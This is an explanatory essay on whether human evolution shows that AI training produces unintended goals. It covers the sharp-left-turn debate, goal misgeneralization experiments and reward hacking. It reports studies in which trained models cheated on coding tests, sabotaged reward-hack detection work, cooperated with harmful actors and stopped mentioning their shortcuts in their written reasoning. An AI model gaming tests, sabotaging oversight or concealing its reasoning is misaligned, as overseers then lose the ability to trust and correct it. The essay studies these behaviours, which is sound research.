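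Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can also improvise. They suggest that this ability may have come from combining more and more specialised mechanisms with a "scope syntax", which tracks where and when a piece of information applies. For example, someone who hears that a bridge is closed on Sundays can plan a detour for Sunday and still use the bridge on Monday.

But adding mechanisms helps an animal only with the problems those mechanisms suit. A mind with excellent mechanisms for choosing food, finding mates and judging character still has no way to repair a failed proof. Most of the explanation for IVF or Wiles's proof therefore has to come from the scope syntax, which is the least developed part of the proposal. Cosmides and Tooby themselves call it a profound puzzle how improvisational intelligence is possible.

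### Drives or preferences

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and David Spurrett disagree about whether animals, including people, need preferences to act well or can mostly rely on drives. According to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), Sterelny argued in a 2003 book that animals need something like beliefs because the outside world is misleading and other species exploit simple rules, as when a cuckoo's egg looks like a reed warbler's own. But the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so signals such as thirst should be reliable, and an animal could manage with a fixed ranking of drives in which the more urgent one wins. Sterelny thinks that humans do have some preferences (represented goals that they can reason toward), but that drives still control much of what they do.

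Spurrett replies that honest signals can still be ambiguous. Sweeteners, for example, activate the receptors for sugar without any dishonest signalling within the body. A need can also have several remedies. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move, and even a perfect signal of cold would not determine which it should do.

A fixed ranking also prevents an animal from making trade-offs. An animal that always puts thirst before hunger would choose a place with 100 millilitres of water and no food over one with 95 millilitres and a large meal. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) describes an experiment in which rats did make trade-offs, weighing electrical stimulation of a reward area in the brain against sugar solution and against a combination of the two.

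People also make such trade-offs, for instance when a woman stops taking the pill because of side effects or parents decide against a third child. These decisions are hard to explain by a ranking in which one drive always overrides the others.

However, a preference in Spurrett's sense is only a state that represents how valuable an action or outcome is. It need not represent a goal, so a stored value an animal has learned by repetition would qualify. Spurrett suggests that he and Sterelny may partly be using different words for the same thing, and he concedes that no organism has complete and consistent preferences. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny compares three models of human agency and argues that all of them are important. Evidence of trade-offs therefore counts against a fixed ranking of drives but leaves open whether people make the trade-offs by planning.

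### When the two models make the same predictions

Most of these theories combine local rules with some planning, which makes it harder to choose between the heuristic-bundle and explicit-goal models. Suppose a person has several motives whose weights depend on the situation, as in the heuristic-bundle model, but each motive favours plans for their expected outcomes, as in the explicit-goal model. If Uᵢ(o) is how much motive i favours outcome o, the score of a plan p in situation s is

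score(p, s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · [Σₒ P(o | p, s) · Uᵢ(o)]

Changing the order of the sums gives

score(p, s) = Σₒ P(o | p, s) · [Σᵢ wᵢ(s) · Uᵢ(o)]

The first line describes a bundle of motives that each favour certain plans. The second describes a single planner whose desires (in square brackets) change with the situation. Every plan gets the same score on both lines, so no choice could show which description is right. A large enough bundle that includes planning and a goal pursuer with enough context-dependent goals behave alike.

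This equivalence holds only if every motive takes account of outcomes. Observers can still distinguish people who plan from people who have only local rules, and people with stable desires from people whose desires depend on where they are.

A new goal is a good test of planning, because someone with only local rules must learn separately what to do for each goal. If 1,000 facts about the world each bear on 50 goals, that person must learn 50,000 links between them, while a planner needs only the facts and the goals. A planner can therefore use old knowledge for a new purpose without more practice. People often do this. For example, a commuter who knows the city's roads can drive to a hospital for the first time, and Wiles used Iwasawa theory in the same way.

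Another test is how many actions change when one piece of news makes a goal pointless or out of reach. A couple who learn that they cannot conceive naturally may stop using contraception, book an appointment at a clinic and cancel a holiday to pay for treatment, all in the same week. If they were following local rules, the rules would change one by one, as each action turned out badly. Chu and Schulz's participants passed only part of this test, because some kept to a goal that had become pointless.

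To test whether desires are stable, an experimenter can change the surroundings without changing what people know. Suppose a dieter's desire for sweetness, at full strength, adds 10 to the value of a cake, and the aim of controlling their weight subtracts 6. If the desire is at 20% strength at home and full strength in front of the shop shelf, the cake is worth 0.2 × 10 − 6 = −4 at home and 10 − 6 = 4 in the shop. The dieter will refuse the cake at home, buy it in the shop, and have a reason to plan a route that avoids the shelf. A person with stable desires would make the same decision in both places. They might still avoid the shelf if they found resisting the cake unpleasant, so the experimenter also needs to check whether they buy it when they come across it unexpectedly.

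The popcorn experiments suggest that people's desires shift with their surroundings, since a picture or a cinema setting made some people favour popcorn they had little reason to want. People seem to plan too well to be following purely local rules, but their desires depend too much on their surroundings for them to be pursuing one fixed set of goals.

### The choice of examples

The table overrepresents drives that misfire, because researchers and popular writers notice those, and few people write about drives that still work in cities. A thirsty office worker still gets water, though from a tap, which early humans did not have. The urge to breathe works as well in an underground car park as it did on the savannah. Pain makes people take a hand off an electric hob and keep their weight off a sprained ankle. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so pain clearly still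 protects everyone else.

Drives that work can depend on cues just as much as drives that misfire. The urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and only weakly to a lack of oxygen. The two normally occur together, but a worker in a tank full of nitrogen continues to breathe out carbon dioxide, so he or she feels no need for air and can pass out without warning. So although the selection of examples exaggerates how often modern life makes drives fail, it is less of a problem for the conclusion that drives follow cues.

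The evidence for planning has a similar bias, because Wiles and IVF patients stand out for their effort. Sampling ordinary moments would give a better estimate of how often people plan. In 2002 Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy reported diary studies in which students recorded once an hour what they were doing. Between a third and a half of the entries described things the students did almost every day, usually in the same place. Many of these repeated actions may still have been goal-directed.

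## Whether evidence from human evolution carries over to AI training

Researchers have long used human drives as evidence about artificial intelligence. Developers build a system such as a chatbot by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Gradient descent* is the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error or raise reward. Each step moves a parameter θ slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

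new θ = θ − η × (rate at which the error rises with θ)

The number η sets the size of the step. Developers choose what counts as an error, but they do not write goals into the parameters. Natural selection also produced minds that pursue goals without anyone writing the goals in, and this resemblance is the basis of an argument with three premises:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
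2. Humans came to want other things, and pursue them at the expense of fitness when new technology allows it.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the ways that matter here.

The conclusion is that developers who train a system to do X will not necessarily get a system that wants X. The third premise often goes unstated, though many of the objections are to it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, makes an influential comparison between evolution and AI training. They call a training process a "base optimizer", and a trained system a "mesa-optimizer" if it runs its own search for ways to achieve some objective. In these terms, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. They distinguish the objective a system uses from the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour.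 Their modest conclusion about humans is that people who act in new ways to pursue their own objectives can do very badly by evolution's standard.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of disaster from advanced AI, expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside its training conditions. He expects that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intend, will "predictably" fail to do the same. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When people later became able to reason about reproductive fitness, they did not start eating for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

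Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky has explained why abilities might carry over to new conditions better than goals do. Steven Byrnes quotes him in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects, but a wrong goal causes no failure as long as it produces the right behaviour in every training case. In the explicit-goal formula, training keeps correcting P but corrects U only where a difference in U changes what the system does.

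Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Selection favoured tastes that led our ancestors to energy, but people ended up with a complicated set of preferences, including one for frozen over melted ice cream, and then invented low-calorie sweeteners such as sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted this from the selection pressure alone, and that what an AI system ends up caring about will be just as hard to predict from its training.

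### Two ways to match evolution with training

The argument treats evolution as the counterpart of gradient descent. But people also learn during their lives, and that learning resembles gradient descent too. The two comparisons assign different roles to the same human facts:

| Human case | If evolution corresponds to gradient descent | If lifetime learning corresponds to gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
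| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The designer's choice of network, learning rule and reward |
| Inclusive fitness | The training reward | The designer's reason for choosing that reward |
| Innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness | Drives that the system acquired in training | The training reward |
| Learning from childhood onward | Events after training | Gradient descent |
| Modern surroundings | New conditions after training | New training data |

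In the evolutionary comparison, natural selection trained humans in the ancestral environment, and modern life tests them in new conditions. Liking ice cream is then a failure of a trained system. Humans learned to pursue something in food that accompanied energy, and once they had the means, they made an exaggerated version that was absent from their training. The comparison implies that developers should expect their systems to acquire similar unintended drives, even when the developers reward exactly the right thing.

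If AI training is compared to human learning, a child comes to want ice cream much as the baby in the shard theory example comes to want juice. The child learned to want what the reward circuit rewarded, so nothing went wrong with the training. On this view, developers should be careful about what they reward.

What contraception shows also depends on the comparison. If AI training is like evolution, couples on the pill resemble a system that defeats the purpose of its training as soon as it can. If it is more like learning within a lifetime, the couples are not ignoring anything their training rewarded, because no reward in the brain ever depended on the number of descendants. They resemble a chatbot whose developers want satisfied customers but reward it for high ratings. Such a chatbot may learn to flatter people, which is still a serious problem, but the developers can look for it by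 examining the reward they chose.

Dieters who avoid the sweets aisle are more relevant if AI training is compared to learning within a human lifetime than if it is compared to evolution. They have learned an aim that opposes one of their own rewards, which suggests that a trained system might not pursue its reward either. If evolution is the counterpart of training, the dieters' behaviour comes after training and is little evidence about what training does.

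Which comparison is better depends partly on how much of adult motivation is learned. In an answer posted under *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm and its reward function. He contrasts this with the view of Steven Pinker and of Cosmides and Tooby, who give lifetime learning a smaller role, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. If genes specify many adult motives, then evolution did shape what adults want, which supports the evolutionary comparison. Sexual desire fits this comparison fairly well, but a wish to prove Fermat's Last Theorem fits it badly because selection cannot have acted on that wish.

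### Pope's objection about reward circuits

Quintin Pope, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, rejects the evolutionary comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that evolution shaped reward circuits and learning rules, while learning shaped adult minds. On this view, people in ancestral and modern surroundings are the products of two separate training runs on different data, rather than one trained system in two settings. The differences between them therefore do not show how a system behaves when it leaves training.

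Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time selection takes to adjust the genes once. In most species this learning is lost when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers have no comparable untapped source of improvement, because they already use most of their computing power on long training runs and very little on an outer search over designs. To repeat what happened with humans, Pope says, they would have to build a learner whose reward ignored human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer search received, and leave it unsupervised.

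In another essay from the same year, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope points out that the ancestral environment contained no ice cream, so selection could not act on people's response to it. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI system directly on examples of what people value.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* notes that Pope argues the evidence from human evolution supports no side of the debate, including his own. So even if he is right, AI systems could still turn out badly for reasons unrelated to evolution.

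Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out people's ability to judge for themselves which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. People used this ability to create video games, hormonal birth control and ice cream, and so produced their own new environment. An AI system that can invent things might also create options that its training never covered.

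This reply is convincing whichever comparison is used. Pope's distinction undermines the use of ice cream as evidence that training on the right reward produces the wrong desires, but it does not help developers predict how a system will respond to an option that neither they nor the system has thought of yet.

### Whether selection has fitness as its target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputed the first premise in 2023. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. The standard equation for a gene variant's share of a population shows what he means:

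new share = old share × (fitness of the variant ÷ average fitness)

Sotala imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and likes pale ones. Of the moths' 200 copies of the relevant genes, 120 (60 per cent) are a "light" variant and 80 (40 per cent) are a "dark" variant. The breeder picks 80 moths that look pale enough, and each contributes 100 copies of one variant or the other to the next generation. The light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The average fitness is 40, so the light variant's new share is 0.6 × 45 ÷ 40, or 67.5 per cent.

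The breeder was selecting for paleness. The two fitness values only measure how strongly that choice favoured one variant, and they would measure the same thing if the breeder had wanted dark moths. The traits that natural selection favours can also change. Dark moths spread in sooty English cities, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Among bacteria, selection can favour making a toxin while most rivals have no defence, and then favour no longer making it once all the survivors are immune.

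Sotala concludes that evolution never optimised humans for one thing. Selection favoured many traits, such as care for children, sexual jealousy and curiosity, and people still have them. A developer who always rewards the same thing should get an even more reliable result than selection did. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was rewarded for winning games throughout its training.

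A critic replied that old drives can produce entirely new behaviour if the means of satisfying them are not fixed. Fear of death, curiosity and altruism are ancient, but people could not act on them by eradicating smallpox until the twentieth century. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive for doing so and might have cheered. He thinks we would generally be happy with the result if AI systems carried their drives into new situations in such a recognisable way.

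Sotala is right that "optimised for fitness" is loose shorthand, which can wrongly suggest that people once had fitness as a purpose and abandoned it. The mismatch remains even in his terms, since people still like sweetness even when it no longer comes with energy. A developer usually cares about the consequences of a system's behaviour, so a drive that persists without the intended consequences would not reassure them much.

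### What a genome can encode

People may lack a desire for fitness because genes had no practical way to give them one. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky considered an organism born with the concept of fitness and a wish to maximise it. It would not need a separate drive to eat, since it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would stop eating fatty food once it learned that such food now did harm. But people took thousands of years to work out the concept of inclusive fitness, and Pope and Turner think that genes cannot directly attach feelings to learned concepts.

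The human genome is also small compared with a large AI model. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the genome's capacity at about 750 megabytes, since each of its 3 billion DNA bases can hold two bits. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. Gradient descent also adjusts every parameter directly, whereas a gene can influence a brain only by biasing how the brain grows.

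Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing before developers begin to reward them for being helpful, so by then they can already define inclusive fitness or describe what people mean by kindness. Reward can therefore strengthen a connection between behaviour and a concept the model already has. Human drives, by contrast, evolved long before anyone had the concept of fitness.

Having a concept does not mean caring about it. A biologist who uses contraception, for example, understands reproductive fitness without trying to maximize it. The book's supplement similarly argues that a language model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small size helped make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, but the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to fake friendship, so real friendliness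 was a simpler solution. A large neural network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could behave in a friendly way without having a friendly motive.

The difference in capacity therefore removes one reason to expect AI systems to repeat the human failure, since a network can represent what its developers want. It also removes something that may have kept human behaviour consistent with human motives. The explanation of human friendship is a conjecture, and according to the supplement, biologists are still guessing how such traits evolved.

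### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought animal breeding was a closer analogy and suggested a much more tentative conclusion. In his view, humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the wisest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

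A later critic of the book compared AI training to dog breeding. Breeders turned wolves into animals with lower stress hormone levels and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. AI developers have advantages over dog breeders, since they don't have to wait for useful mutations. They can also choose the reward, whereas parents raise children whose brains sometimes make bullying or cheating feel good. But the critic doubted that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might replace us with owners who played with it more.

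A member of MIRI's staff answered the breeding objection with the example of tigers. A tiger's orange coat hides it from deer, which cannot easily tell orange from green. The coat is conspicuous to humans, but selection by deer could not act on that. Similarly, training shapes a system only in the respects that developers measure, and its other properties can vary. Dog breeders started with an animal they knew well and still got pugs that struggle to breathe.

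Another participant in that discussion replied that a network's behaviour is constrained even where nobody measures it. Gradient descent tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data. Whether the simplest function is the one developers want depends on the data, so the question becomes which system a given set of examples favours, rather than how many bad systems are possible.

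In a review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that developers, unlike evolution, deliberately prepare their systems for new situations. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees that this gives some hope but doubts that developers can anticipate enough. He imagines someone who has uploaded their mind to a computer and altered it to care only about accountancy. Harms argues that almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it to treat such a being well, just as nothing prepared our ancestors for condoms.

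The reviewer also asked what in an AI system corresponds to liking sex. Harms lists behaviours that go with good conduct in training but would make bad ultimate goals, such as politeness, telling people what they want to hear, and ending every answer with a question. These are plausible candidates, though ending with a question may be only a local rule. It would be more like sexual desire if the system made plans to bring it about.

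Breeding is a better comparison than evolution when developers can observe and correct a system's behaviour in situations like those where people will use it. It is less informative about situations developers cannot stage. A breeder can see how a dog behaves around children, but developers cannot safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to seize power, and a capable system may recognise a fake one. Christiano doubts that developers will face a single abrupt jump to such situations, because he expects them to keep training their systems as abilities gradually increase. The disagreement over breeding therefore depends partly on how quickly those abilities grow.

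### Whether humans are a success by evolution's standard

Jacob Cannell denies that the human case is a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he points out that humans are more than ten thousand times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence usually turned a species against its own reproduction, we might find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out. He grants that we could not be here to look if our own species had failed in that way. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, so it does not matter to him that few people consciously pursue fitness.

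Critics replied that selection favours genes whose share of the population rises, whether or not the population grows. An invented case shows how the two can separate. Suppose gene A makes its carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but harms the whole population as it spreads:

offspring per non-carrier = 1.05 − 0.2 × (share of the population with A)

When A is very rare, the population grows by about 5 per cent a generation. When everyone has A, each parent leaves 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935 offspring, and the population shrinks. A's share rises throughout, because carriers always have 10 per cent more offspring than their neighbours. Most people today do poorly by the standard of relative share, since they pass up easy ways to have more descendants than others, such as donating sperm.

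Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans do well on any reasonable measure. His critics are right that most selection happens within species, so relative share better describes the process that built human minds. But Cannell's measure is closer to what people want to know about AI, which is whether the outcome will be good by the original standard. The human record is mixed. The population grew enormously while people had few reliable ways to have sex without having children, but fertility has now fallen to about replacement level or below. An AI system with a similar record would serve its developers very well for a long time, then gradually stop as it gained more options.

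### From "can" to "predictably will"

The weak conclusion of the evolution argument is that an agent produced by selecting for X can end up wanting something else. The strong conclusion is that it predictably will, and that the difference will be disastrous. Sotala accepts the weak conclusion and objects only to the strong one.

The human case establishes the weak conclusion, because one example is enough to show that something can happen. Support for the strong conclusion depends on how similar evolution is to training. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training processes produce unintended goals 90 per cent of the time (hypothesis H) or 30 per cent of the time (hypothesis L). Learning about humans changes the odds as follows:

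new odds of H to L = old odds × P(humans diverge | H) ÷ P(humans diverge | L)

If evolution is a fair sample of training processes, the odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3 to 1, and the probability of H rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But if human genes could hardly have encoded a desire for fitness, whatever is true of other training processes, then humans were likely to diverge from fitness under either hypothesis. If the probability of that divergence is, say, 0.95 under H and 0.8 under L, the probability of H rises only to about 54 per cent. The objections about reward circuits and the genome are most useful as explanations of why humans would have diverged from fitness anyway. They make the human case weaker evidence about AI, but they don't make it evidence that AI is safe.

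Some defenders of the book say that its strong conclusion never rested on evolution alone. The philosopher Will MacAskill had criticised the analogy because developers, unlike evolution, can test systems in many environments, shape them finely and look inside them. Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the book uses evolution and some examples of odd AI behaviour only to show that training affects preferences in complicated ways. According to Gillen, the conclusion also depends on further premises, which are that some of these complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built other systems. One critic answered Gillen that few readers would take the book this way, since it does not carefully separate a single training run from developers' whole process of testing and adjustment.

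Gillen's reconstruction is the better argument, whether or not most readers find it in the book. Evolution plays a small part in it, and MacAskill's points then apply to the premises it adds. If developers can spot and fix most complications, the strong conclusion fails even though the analogy is sound within its limited scope.

Harms likewise points to an argument in the book's online material that doesn't mention evolution. Suppose developers reward a robot for painting a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or looks of approval, and any of these would produce a red barn in training. As in the foraging problem, several goals lead to the same choice until the options change. The barn example gives a reason to expect that training leaves goals uncertain, but no reason to expect any particular goal.

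Soares argues that even a near miss in an AI's goals would be disastrous. He grants that caring about one's children looks close to caring about one's genes, but most parents would still love a child who somehow replaced their own DNA with another material. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes the same point. Its pessimist expects the first powerful AI to care as little about its training objective as people would care about DNA. The optimist replies that developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Both have a point, because two goals can agree in every ordinary case but differ in extreme ones, and the optimist's examples are mostly ordinary cases.

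The claim that an AI with unintended goals would cause disaster needs its own defence. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments. A system with a slight preference for bright colours could be safe if it also had a firm aversion to deceiving or harming people. To conclude that disaster would follow, one has to show that such restraints would also fail in new conditions. Human evolution provides little evidence about this, because it involved no attempt to give people a restraint against acting on their other drives at the expense of fitness.

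### Findings about evolution and findings about reward

Some of what we know about human motivation depends on our evolutionary history, and some depends only on learning from reward. What people want depends mostly on evolution. Hunger, sexual desire and tenderness toward infants solved problems that no language model has faced. *The Selfish Machine* describes a similar argument about selfishness and the hunger for power. Competition between organisms would plausibly give intelligent aliens these traits too, but optimists say that machines need not have them because people design machines. However, language models learn from text by people who have all these motives, so they can imitate those motives. They could also learn to seek power if having more resources helped them earn reward.

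Inherited mechanisms also explain some of the flexibility in human and animal motives, such as the rise in appetite after weight loss and the rats' response to salt deprivation. There is no reason to expect an AI system to revalue its goals in this way unless its developers build in a similar mechanism or reward it for doing so.

Peak shift and the persistence of learned values carry over to AI training more easily than the facts about contraception. Hanson's pigeons preferred a colour they had never seen in training, and selection had not prepared them to peck at coloured lights for food. The effect follows from how the birds generalised from rewarded and unrewarded examples, so it could appear in any learner that generalises similarly. Model-free learners, whether rats or programs, also keep a stored value after the reward behind it has become worthless. However, an experiment on pigeons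 cannot show that gradient descent generalises as a pigeon does.

People's taste for diet cola comes from both evolution and learning. Genes make sweetness rewarding, experience links that reward to a particular drink, and each can then provides the reward again. Many AI systems stop learning from reward when their developers release them, so reward would no longer reinforce or correct a mistaken preference. The cola drinker is therefore a better model of a system still being trained with a reward that responds to the wrong feature than of one already in use.

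Research on deliberately chosen goals can inform the debate without relying on claims about evolution. The example of Wiles shows that a mind can acquire a goal its innate rewards do not specify and pursue it by methods it has never used before. It does not show whether gradient descent produces such a mind, or whether that mind would keep its goals as people do. The computer planner in Cheng and colleagues' restaurant game never stayed with its first destination once the other was closer, so planning alone does not produce commitment. An AI system might not over-commit if people do so because they evolved to look reliable to others, but if people do so to save the effort of reconsidering, training could teach a system the same shortcut.

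## How trained AI systems behave when cue and goal come apart

Experimenters can control everything an AI system is exposed to during training and then change a single feature, which nobody can do with a person. These experiments provide more direct evidence about AI than the analogy with human evolution does, and some closely resemble tests of people and other animals.

### An agent that ran past the coin

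*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal its developers did not intend. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin (10 points). During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

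The end of the level corresponds to sweetness in the foraging example, and the coin to energy. An agent that ignores coins still collects many by accident, because they lie in its path, so someone who counted coins would badly overestimate how much the agent was pursuing them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and that the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

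The agent seems to pursue a position, but it may instead have been seeking reward. Its learning had stopped before the test, so it had no chance to discover that the reward had moved. A further experiment by Langosco and colleagues counts against this explanation. The network's critic, the part that learns to predict future reward during training, gave its highest prediction just before the end wall. The researchers made that wall permeable. An agent that went where it predicted reward should have stopped just before the wall, but in all 114 cases the agent went through it and kept moving right.

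Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, an agent earned points by opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had come to treat keys as something like an end in themselves, much as many parents come to treat their children's social position.

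In a maze game, an agent learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was during training. It still relied on the corner when researchers trained it with cheese scattered over a small area around there. An agent can therefore learn to follow a cue instead of the goal even if the cue is slightly unreliable in training, as sweetness must have been for our ancestors.

The failure was easy to reduce once the researchers knew what to vary. The agent did much better when just 2 per cent of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Our ancestors had no such training, since they never encountered diet drinks, which taste sweet but provide almost no calories. Developers can separate a cue from a goal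 in training, but only if they think of the difference beforehand.

The agent in CoinRun could be following a local rule to move right based on whatever is on the screen, or it could represent the end of the level and plan a route to it. The CoinRun results don't show which. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not address whether the network performs its own search.

### A language model and a useless key

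In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of planning inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They had the model move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The prompt described the whole grid and what each symbol meant.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. This resembles the test in which a forager has to fetch a key to get a locked-up drink, but it is easier because the model had been told what keys do and its training text surely mentioned locked doors.

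When the door was removed but the key was left, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, but three-quarters of the wrong ones were toward the key. On other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71 against 76 per cent).

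The model had enough information to see that the key was useless, so this case is closer to the diet cola case than CoinRun is. But it is much weaker evidence of a preference, because someone who drinks diet cola for twenty years clearly likes it, while a model that takes an occasional detour may just have reasoned badly about the route.

To investigate the mechanism, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's upcoming steps. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity held less information about the layout and later steps and more about the next move.

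A probe can find information that a network never uses, so decoding a map from the model does not prove that the model plans with it. But the model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps, even when those maps described the grid inaccurately. A simple rule for approaching goal symbols would not need a map or a sequence of future steps, so these results are better evidence for planning than anything in CoinRun.

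### Shortcuts to reward

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. In other cases, the reward itself is flawed. For example, developers may reward a model when its code passes automated tests, which usually means that the code works. But the model can also earn the reward without doing the task, for instance by making the testing program report success before any test has run. This is called *reward hacking*. The code can then pass the tests without working, just as food can taste sweet without supplying much energy.

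In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, for example by cooperating with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

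None of the human misfires described earlier spreads like this. For example, a taste for diet cola does not make people dishonest. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who cheat also tend to do other bad things. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in nearly every case, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Rewarding the same action therefore had very different effects depending on what the surrounding text implied about it.

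Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The popcorn experiments suggested that people's motives also depend on their surroundings. The model's safety training, however, had covered only one of the two settings.

Training can make a language model's written reasoning less reliable as a substitute for the reasons that experimenters often ask people to give. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that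 the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The fall of 61 per cent refers to words, so it does not mean that the model openly took 61 per cent fewer shortcuts. Suppose that it took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the 26 per cent rise reflects their true number:

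| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these rough figures, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The run was small and was not part of training any model Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

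People's accounts of their motives can also be poor guides to their behaviour. Hall's participants reported no more hunger or pleasure on the diet that made them overeat, but they had no reason to hide anything and probably did not know why they ate more. The Google run shows that training can weaken the link between what a system writes and what it does, which is a reason to rely on tests of behaviour to find out what a model pursues.

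### Consistent or incoherent failures

The CoinRun agent failed in the same way again and again. Other failures look more like accidents, in which a system does something different each time and none of it serves any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

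error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. For programming tasks, the error is the average share of tests that the code fails. These three models are invented:

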